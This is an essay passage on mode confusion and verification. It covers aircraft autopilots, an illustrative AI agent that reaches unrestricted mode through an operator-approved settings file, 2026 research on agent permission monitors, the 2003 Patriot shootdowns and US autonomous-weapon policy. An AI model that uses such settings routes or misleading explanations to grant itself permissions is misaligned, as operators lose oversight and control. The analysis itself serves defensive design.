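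Joshi and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV and the theorem prover PVS. NuSMV is mostly automatic but gives one counterexample at a time. PVS derives results by logical rules instead of visiting states. It takes more skill, but a failed proof shows all the remaining gaps at once. Unlike NuSMV, PVS could also express the claim that any two states with different modes look different on the pilots' displays. This was true of their model if both pilots' displays count. However, the effect of pressing one pilot's flight director switch depended partly on the other pilot's flight director, whose status appears only on the other side of the cockpit. The crew of Asiana 214 had a similar problem with their two switches.

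Miller and Potts (1999), in *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*, had used the same approach on an earlier model. They tried to prove that no mode changes without a crew input, and the failed proof revealed three indirect mode changes. They also tried to prove that every crew input changes some mode, and found seven cases in which the system ignores a crew input. They kept the corrected proofs and reran them after each design change, and more often than not at least one failed. Rerunning proofs this way is probably the most practical use of the method, since a designer who adds a mode will rarely think through its effect on all the others.

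### An illustration with the four-mode agent

The AI agent on the shared server is invented for illustration, and its model is small enough to check by hand. The agent's four modes are read only, ask first, automatic review (where a classifier decides) and unrestricted. The invariant is that only an explicit user action can put the agent in unrestricted mode.

To check this, the model has to remember what the user did. A variable called `user_chose` becomes true when the operator selects unrestricted mode and confirms, and false when the operator selects another mode or presses stop. The invariant is then

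if mode = unrestricted, then user_chose = true.

First suppose there are no settings files. The operator can select any mode or press stop, a classifier failure moves the agent from automatic review to ask first or read only, and an update can move it from ask first to automatic review. The model leaves out the requirement for a fresh backup. This omission is safe because it only gives the operator more freedom. The invariant holds in all four combinations of the two variables that the system can reach from ask first mode: unrestricted with `user_chose` true, and each of the other three modes with it false.

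We can now add back one indirect mode change, the settings file that sets the agent's mode when the agent opens the folder that contains it. The model needs a third variable to record whether the file names unrestricted mode, and a rule that lets the agent create the file if the operator approves.

| Event | Mode | File names unrestricted | `user_chose` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ask first | No | False |
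| Operator approves a request to save a small text file | Ask first | Yes | False |
| Agent opens the folder again | Unrestricted | Yes | False |

The last row breaks the invariant after two events. If the folder came from someone else with the file already in it, one event is enough to break it.

One possible repair is to require approval for every change to a settings file. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose agents must always ask before writing to their own configuration, because such a write could change their permissions. This kind of rule prevents silent changes, but it doesn't fix this trace, which already includes an approval. If we counted that approval as an explicit user action, the check would pass, but the operator who thought they were approving a text file would be no safer. "Explicit user action" has to mean something the user does in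 order to change the mode.

A better repair is for the agent to ignore any file in the folder that names unrestricted mode. Claude Code does this for its equivalent mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If a project's settings file is set to bypass permission prompts, the session starts in manual mode. A default in the user's own settings can still make the bypass mode available, so a full check would also have to cover who can change those settings. The designer could then claim that there is no other way into the mode and look for more counterexamples, such as a saved session that reopens in its old mode.

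### Leaving the AI model's choices open

The illustration has no rules for how the agent decides what to do next. An autopilot follows fixed control laws within each mode, but a language model can respond to the same request in more ways than anyone can list. The usual solution is to assume that the AI model might try anything, and to verify only the software that allows or blocks its actions. This requires enforced modes, because there is no such software to verify if a mode is only an instruction to the AI model.

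*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, takes this approach. Its monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and keeps the results only if its policy allows them. The researchers write the policy in Lean, a language with computer-checked proofs, so they can prove, for example, that the agent never gets network access after reading a sensitive file. But they assume that the agent cannot alter the monitor or its rules, and the settings file in the illustration violates that kind of assumption.

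*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Amazon, comes closer to proving the invariant itself. It proves that no agent can grant itself authority, and that when one agent starts another, the new agent's initial authority never exceeds its parent's. The system represents authority as digital tokens. Its build process is supposed to prevent forged tokens, but there is no proof that it does.

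*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives a small example of why even a change that seems only to widen permissions needs checking. An agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A. Someone widens the first to cover either file. If the agent then deletes A before B, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time. A single successful test run would not reveal either problem. The researchers tested their checks on 51 permission changes they had written. The checks approved all 21 that kept every permitted workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. An approved change may still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two breaks no workflow but allows a second email.

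Other groups search every state of a small model, as Rushby did. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports an agent model with 273 reachable states and five invariants, one of which is that the agent never creates its own permission to write. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) covers 4,608 configurations of approval rules and usage limits, with 203,712 states in total. An invariant can hold simply because it rules nothing out, so both projects also removed safeguards on purpose to test whether the checker would detect the change. It detected all five broken models in the first project and all ten in the second.

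None of this makes the agent's behaviour within a mode safe. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system that gives formal guarantees for an agent's whole plan. In one study they cite, a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single study of one kind of task, but the difficulty seems general, since a permission check applies to individual actions and a harmful plan can consist of permitted ones.

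### State explosion and the gap between model and program

Each part added to a model multiplies the number of states. Ten copies of the four-mode agent, running independently, have 4¹⁰ or about a million combinations of modes. Rushby describes searching tens of millions of states as routine, so this is manageable. But *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that Claude Code goes back to prompting after a certain number of denials, and that each background agent keeps its own count. Including that count in our model, with only three values for each of the ten agents, raises the total to about 62 billion states.

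Designers can reduce the number of states to check by limiting how many of each item the model includes. *Anumati* (2026) checks nine properties of a consent protocol for agents with at most three policy versions, and its results don't automatically extend to a fourth. Designers can also reduce the checker's input, as in *ActGov* (2026), which converts an agent's context into a limited set of structured records before applying its rules. Theorem provers avoid the problem of too many states because they don't visit them one by one, but they need more expert work.

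The program may also differ from the model. *AgentRFC* (2026) addresses this by replaying a model checker's counterexamples against live software, which confirms that a fault is real but can't rule out others. The alternative is to test the software directly. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Resham Joshi (2026) lists 83 statements that should hold for the program around an AI model and tags 56 as tested in Joshi's own software. For a statement about every case, "tested" means only that no counterexample was found in the cases tried. Another 15 are tagged "open", which means they are unresolved or Joshi found them to be false. These include the main statement about modes and the precedence of permission rules.

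### What the operator believes

Rushby's method requires the operator's mental model of the system, which can't be observed directly. Rushby suggests deriving it from training materials, or using the mental model of one aircraft to check another, such as by checking an A320 pilot's beliefs against how an A340 behaves. The second approach could work well for AI agents, whose users often learn one version and then receive an update. But many of those users have had no training, so there may be no manual from which to derive the model.

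Bredereke and Lankenau report that Hourizi and Johnson doubt that removing mode confusion would by itself prevent many crashes, because they think the underlying problem is that operators don't perceive enough to keep track of the mode. Rushby concedes that the method cannot represent an overloaded operator or one who recalls the wrong mental model. Hourizi and Johnson's objection seems right about some accidents, but the MD-88 captain had just checked the display, and a change to the autopilot's rules would have kept the aircraft at 5,000 feet.

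With AI agents, the system can also influence the operator's beliefs. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proves that an agent's action goes ahead only if a person approved it beforehand, assuming that the person decides from a trusted description of the action. When the person could rely on the agent's explanation instead, the checker found a counterexample. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) similarly notes that an agent unable to change its own permissions may still write text that changes them once a person approves it. The small text file that the operator approved in the illustration is an example.

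## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and automatic engagement

People who approve a machine's actions often have to rely on the machine's description of the situation. The crews of Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, had to do so during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when their missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Both times, Patriot's software had reported an enemy missile that did not exist. In the first incident, the crew fired. In the second, the launch seems to have been automatic, following an order that the officer apparently meant only to ready the launchers.

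### Two engagement modes and two launcher settings

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control van with two operators. Its software tracks objects in the air and classifies them by their speed, flight path and replies to identification signals. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two engagement modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system picks out threats but can't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

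The launchers have a separate setting, either standby or ready, so there are four combinations:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator approves |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and a greater risk of misclassifying it. Early studies suggested that its automatic rules handled ambiguous cases badly, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use them. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because these ballistic missiles left too little time for people to handle each step. By 2002, automatic engagement was the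 default in Army guidance, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification request and got no reply. The crew then fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

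The ministry does not name the battery's engagement mode. Paul Scharre writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the US think tank CNAS, that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved the launch. That fits the ministry's account of a crew launching the missile, but Scharre gives no source for the mode. Hawley implies that batteries were generally in automatic mode at the time.

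Both accounts could be right. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, write that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles automatically in both Gulf wars, with operators monitoring. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the crew may have had to decide whether to fire, even with the battery in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The published inquiry summaries don't settle this or identify who set the mode.

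The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. The ministry lists the battery's autonomous operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the crew was working without its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal (2004) shortened this to "autonomous mode", which readers could easily take to mean that the battery fired by itself.

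The crew knew they were firing, so they were mistaken about the target, not the mode. They had little evidence against the software's classification. The Tornado's encrypted transponder, which should have answered the identification request, had probably lost power without a warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the Patriot battery. The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

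More time might have saved the aircraft, because the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry also found that the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments. The crew could have questioned the symbol if they had a minute, but could do little more than accept or reject it in ten seconds.

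US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

### The F-16 that fired on a battery

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that the battery had locked on to prepare for firing.

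StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) gives a different account without citing a source. In that account, the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, and the software apparently recognised the F-16 as friendly. If so, the unattended battery correctly held its fire in automatic mode. But Central Command's statement does not mention the mode, so the incident is weak evidence for or against automatic engagement.

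### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at any target before a launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby. This prevented immediate launches, but it also meant that the two engagement modes behaved identically until someone readied a launcher, so an officer who was wrong about the mode would see no sign of the mistake.

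On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier when Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets. Hawley doesn't know whether the tactical director was unaware of the mode or forgot it under pressure. Either would be mode confusion, since the same order would not have launched missiles in the other mode.

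Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter once embedded with the same battalion, published a similar account thirteen years before Hawley. In *Blue On Blue* (2004), Riggs cites Army sources who said an officer at the command centre told a battery called Echo to bring up its launchers, and this started an automated launch of two missiles. Riggs had left by then and did not see it happen. Scharre also tells the story, but he relies partly on correspondence with Hawley, so his version is not independent confirmation.

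In its official summary, Central Command instead found that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The newspaper's account mentions neither automatic mode nor a readiness order. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, without explaining how.

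Hawley and Riggs are probably right about the sequence. Hawley's team read documents from the inquiries, and he reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. The board would be unlikely to make that complaint against someone who had deliberately ordered the engagement. Central Command may have described the readiness order by its effect, since Hawley calls it tantamount to an order to engage. The officer's intent is harder to establish, because Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, and someone who had ordered a mistaken launch would have a reason to say afterwards that they had only meant to prepare.

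The sources also disagree about what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false track, and that the interceptor used its own seeker to look for a missile and found the F/A-18. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol suggests a combination of these explanations, in which interference between neighbouring radars created false targets that the software then matched to real aircraft.

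### Trusting the software

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success because batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But it found that three shortfalls contributed to the friendly-fire incidents: unreliable identification signals, poor sharing of information between air-defence systems, and a way of operating that did not suit the war. Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

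That approach was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights, so even if the system very rarely mistook aircraft for missiles, it could still target more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed, so its findings explain the conditions behind the shootdowns better than the specific cause of either launch.

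Hawley argues that supervising automation is a separate skill that the Army had not taught. An operator who no longer guides each engagement has to watch for hours, keep track of the surrounding aircraft, know when the software is likely to be wrong, and intervene within seconds. The Army cut training and crew experience after 1991. Its own inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticised the training for "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little preparation. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army acknowledged that a focus on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills needed to track aircraft decay.

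Hawley says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Bredereke and Lankenau's test for modes, under which two settings that behave alike are one mode, leads to the same conclusion. If operators approve whatever the software recommends, semi-automatic mode differs from automatic mode only by a short delay. Hawley thinks the military's requirement for "positive human control", which resembles the Pentagon's later policy on autonomous weapons, often meant little more than having somebody at the console.

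It is less clear that training would solve the problem. Hawley had made much of this argument in an unpublished 1992 paper, eleven years before the shootdowns. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still frequent. But the test crews had completed their training without reaching the required standard, so the tests are weak evidence of what well-trained crews could do. Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training would be, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

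### Restrictions on automatic mode

Commanders imposed tighter limits after the F/A-18's loss. They barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art, a newsletter whose article on the F-16 incident draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. Hawley describes a broader restriction, saying that the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, prohibited them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence.

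The restrictions may not have taken effect immediately. According to Riggs, Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once on the day after the shootdown, while the battery was out of contact with its command centre. The battery still had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

Requiring outside authorisation is a way to prevent such accidents, but it leaves troops less protected because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain authorisation. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No further ballistic missiles needed intercepting, so nobody found out how much protection the troops had lost.

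### How the Navy uses Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system, has similar modes. In Auto SM mode, it identifies threats and alerts the crew, who decide whether to fire. In Auto-Special mode, it fires at targets that meet preset criteria unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services nevertheless treat automation differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy favours human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and advises sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply.

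The Army later tested a somewhat similar arrangement. Hawley reports that the 2006 software trial included a new coordination centre in the battalion command post, which he compares to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. If the new centre worked, it would take over firing decisions from the two-person van and the old command centre.

People can also be wrong when the automation is right. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that training people to be sceptical of a system does not remove the risk. But the manual they quote dates from three years after the shootdown, so it is poor evidence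 of what the crew had learned. They also don't compare how often Patriot and Aegis make mistakes, so their comparison doesn't show which approach is safer. It does show that a service can run nearly the same modes with very different staffing and defaults.

### Did automatic mode cause the deaths?

A crew fired the missile that destroyed the Tornado, so automatic mode probably did not cause the loss. Automatic mode would have produced the same launch, perhaps sooner. According to the RAF inquiry, a working encrypted transponder would have prevented the engagement. Narrower classification criteria or better communications might also have prevented it. Human control of the trigger did not prevent this shootdown, yet CNA (2018), a US research organisation, observed that many participants in UN talks on autonomous weapons saw such control as a cure-all.

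It is harder to say whether semi-automatic mode would have saved the F/A-18. If Hawley and Riggs are right, the missiles would not have launched when they did. Echo's crew might still have approved the launch seconds later, since their screens showed a missile heading for their own position, and another battery and the command centre appeared to confirm it. But the operators could have checked the target's speed by pressing one button, and Riggs's sources say the missiles had launched before anyone did. About 100 miles to the south, the crew of Alpha battery saw the other F/A-18 displayed as a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch but also more time, so they examined the flight data and held their fire. Semi-automatic mode would have given Echo's crew a chance to do the same, though possibly a very short one.

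Misclassification is a more plausible common cause, because neither launch makes sense without it. Patriot had already targeted friendly aircraft twice during a military exercise in March 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers in Kuwait respond to what looked like an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missiles, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units in Kuwait about them.

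Failed identification signals and isolation explain the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system performed very poorly in general, but public accounts do not establish that White's transponder failed. Echo's command centre also confirmed the track, whereas the battery that shot down the Tornado had only a relayed radio link to its headquarters. According to Central Command, the matching reports from two batteries made everyone more confident that the missile was real. If Postol is right about interference, those reports were not independent, because neighbouring radars could have helped create the same false target. A link to the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft would have been a better check than a second Patriot battery.

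## Weapons that switch between operator approval and autonomous engagement

A Patriot battery fills several vehicles, but much smaller weapons now offer a similar choice of modes. One well-documented example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) describe in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The manufacturer, DoDAAM, first designed the gun to carry out every step of an attack by itself. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added safeguards and offered three modes:

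- An operator unlocks the gun with a password and gives it permission to shoot.
- The gun works by itself while an operator supervises and can override it.
- The gun works by itself with nobody supervising.

DoDAAM said that all its customers used the mode that requires permission. The company is our only source for this, but the claim is plausible, since buyers had asked for the safeguards.

The Altius 600 and 700 drones, from the American company Anduril, are a newer example. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that they can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in a swarm. Anduril has marketed them as weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator must decide whether to engage each target a drone finds.

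It is unclear how strictly the Altius is limited to engagements an operator has approved. Just Security attributes the restriction to both the system's design and standard operating procedure, but also notes that militaries restrict some weapons through doctrine and policy alone. If only a procedure requires approval, the weapon itself does not enforce it, and a unit under pressure could stop asking for approval without changing any software.

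### Drones that lose their radio link

Approval also depends on a working radio link, which an enemy can jam, so several recent drones can continue without one. They differ in how much they do alone. The next three examples come from Just Security.

Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target), could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their link to the operator. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. After that, a drone that lost its signal could adjust its own flight path, identify and prioritise targets with its camera, and detonate on impact. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

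Loss of signal triggers an indirect mode change. For the Switchblade, the condition is that an operator has already selected a target. The software initiates the change, though enemy jamming may have caused it. Nobody can then call off the attack, even if a civilian vehicle pulls up beside the target. In this respect the Switchblade is no worse than an ordinary homing missile, which often cannot be recalled either. The V2U raises a further problem because no person chose the target.

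### How to class a weapon with both settings

The US military's rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets" without further input from anyone once an operator has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone like the Altius could meet both definitions, because the first depends on what the weapon can do and the second on how it is meant to be used.

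The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. This covers most weapons with a switch, because the requirement explicitly includes those with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. The most autonomous intended mode therefore determines how the weapon is classified, even if troops never select it.

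The requirement for senior review depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, which leaves a gap. Suppose two drones run identical software that can attack without operator approval, but the Pentagon plans to use that function on only one of them. Only that drone needs the review, although a later commander could switch the function on in the other within seconds. The directive does require commanders to get senior approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that would need it, and officials must document why a weapon is exempt. These safeguards are weaker than removing the function because they depend on people following the rules.

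Classing weapons purely by what they could do would include too many, since a software update could probably make almost any armed drone with a camera autonomous. Reviewing them all would tell officials little about which ones matter. A more practical test is whether the operator or commander can switch to the autonomous mode without installing new software. If they can, the weapon should count as autonomous regardless of anyone's intentions. New software would be a modification, which the directive covers separately.

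It is also unclear what counts as a target the operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive, where it is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks. The article suggests that the Pentagon has not said how broad a target group may be. The directive's glossary does exclude general classes of targets, so an operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a particular model has not selected a target. The scattered formation remains a hard case because the operator chose those tanks, but the drones would have to determine which tanks they were.

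The directive's main exemption from senior review covers autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises and the targets are objects, not people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify. The exemption is reasonable because a crew may have only seconds to react. But it relies on a supervisor being able to step in when the software misclassifies an aircraft, and the Patriot shootdowns happened under this kind of use.

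### Activation, displays and testing

The senior review concerns whether the military may have a weapon at all. Other parts of the directive bear more directly on mode confusion, and they apply even to weapons exempt from that review. They require the interface to make clear to trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

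These are good requirements, and the first is close to a definition of mode awareness. A Patriot display that met the first requirement would have warned the tactical director that readying a launcher would also fire it. But the requirements are general, and the directive does not say that a weapon must signal a mode change or require confirmation before entering a more autonomous mode. A label in the corner of a screen could arguably count as transparent feedback, although airline pilots miss many mode changes that are displayed more prominently.

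The directive also requires a weapon to end an attack or get new input from an operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other constraints that its commander intended. Under this cautious fallback, a weapon that has lost its link to the operator would have to end the attack, because it could not get new input.

The directive comes closest to the language of modes in its testing requirements. It defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", much like the vector of modes that Degani and colleagues used in 1995. A state transition matrix describes how the system can move from one state to another. After a software change, testers must look for new operating states. Each new or revised state then gets extra testing, as the Pentagon's operational test office directs, and changes to the matrix "may require" new operational tests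 of the whole system.

That "may" is important because a new transition can be more dangerous than a new state. The AI agent's settings file, for example, added an unguarded way into an existing mode without adding a new one. An update that returns a weapon to autonomous mode when the link comes back would be the same kind of change. Testing the whole system after every such change would be expensive, but a model checker could search the new matrix for forbidden routes at little cost.

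A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. An approval that covers both modes would probably also cover an update that changed the default mode. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A legislative provision listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was issued and how long it would last.

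Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and ordered a review of it every year after that. As of 2 December, there appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update. On 23 September Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the existing senior review as the current one. An unpublished revision could exist, but the 2023 text is the latest public version.

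The White House did not specify which rules the Pentagon should change. Its memorandum tells the military to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test AI systems rigorously and make sure they are reliable and controllable. An official could cite it to support either a shorter review or a stricter one, but its complaints about "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations make a shorter one more likely.

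The White House wants contracts to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would limit a supplier's control over a weapon's mode by stopping it from quietly changing a default in an update or switching off a function it considered unsafe. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon had already taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

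CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive, which dates from 2012, had no fixed revision cycle before the annual review. The Pentagon had updated it only once, in 2023.

### Gallego's objections and the case for speed

A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In the letter, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. His most original argument is that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might restrict or revoke the US military's access to bases there. An adversary would then have a motive to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

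Gallego asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed that threat and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June. The following week he told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he had heard nothing back. He also said that removing people from decisions to kill makes killing easier, and therefore makes it easier to go to war.

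A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is misleading if it means that someone approves each attack. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it also sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further input from an operator. With these weapons, people exercise judgment when they set limits beforehand and when they decide to activate the weapon.

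The case for faster fielding rests mainly on what adversaries are doing. The White House argues that competitors are already deploying autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on AI would be out of date within six months and that the United States had to be able to respond to new enemy capabilities. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejecting "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating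 by October 2027.

Wood and Hamilton argue that a weapon that recognises targets with machine learning works better if its developers keep retraining it on recent battlefield data. But developers can produce a new version before testers have finished with the old one, so if the review comes only at the end, troops always get an outdated model. Each new version still needs testing, because even a small change in the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. They propose placing legal and military advisers inside arms companies so that review happens during development.

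Speed matters most in defending people against incoming drones and missiles, and that is where the existing rules are loosest. Supervised defensive weapons are already exempt from the senior review, and a waiver is available for urgent needs. The argument for relaxing the review therefore applies mostly to offensive weapons, where a few months' delay is less likely to lead to deaths in any particular week. The delay might still matter in a long war. Ukraine's experience, which Wood and Hamilton cite, suggests that armies can adapt their software within days.

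Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive as a Pentagon official in 2022, is less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that the current text was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust seems justified for weapons that fail often, since soldiers notice and complain, but less so for weapons that fail rarely. For example, the military took Patriot to war in 2003 even though the system had already targeted friendly aircraft in an exercise.

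Congress may take some of the decision away from the Pentagon. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that, as Liang explains, would write the current review into law. Weapons would have to let operators intervene, and the military would have to record the data and logic used to select targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. On 22 October, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include such protections.

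### What a treaty inspector could check

An international ban would be harder to enforce than a national rule. Inspectors can count missiles or measure an aircraft's range, but a drone that needs approval looks identical to the same drone with approval switched off. A government could show inspectors drones set to require approval, then change the setting after they leave. Reading the software would help only if inspectors could also be sure that every drone ran the same software, including the ones they never saw. Few governments would let foreigners examine their weapons' code, because it would reveal how to defeat the weapons.

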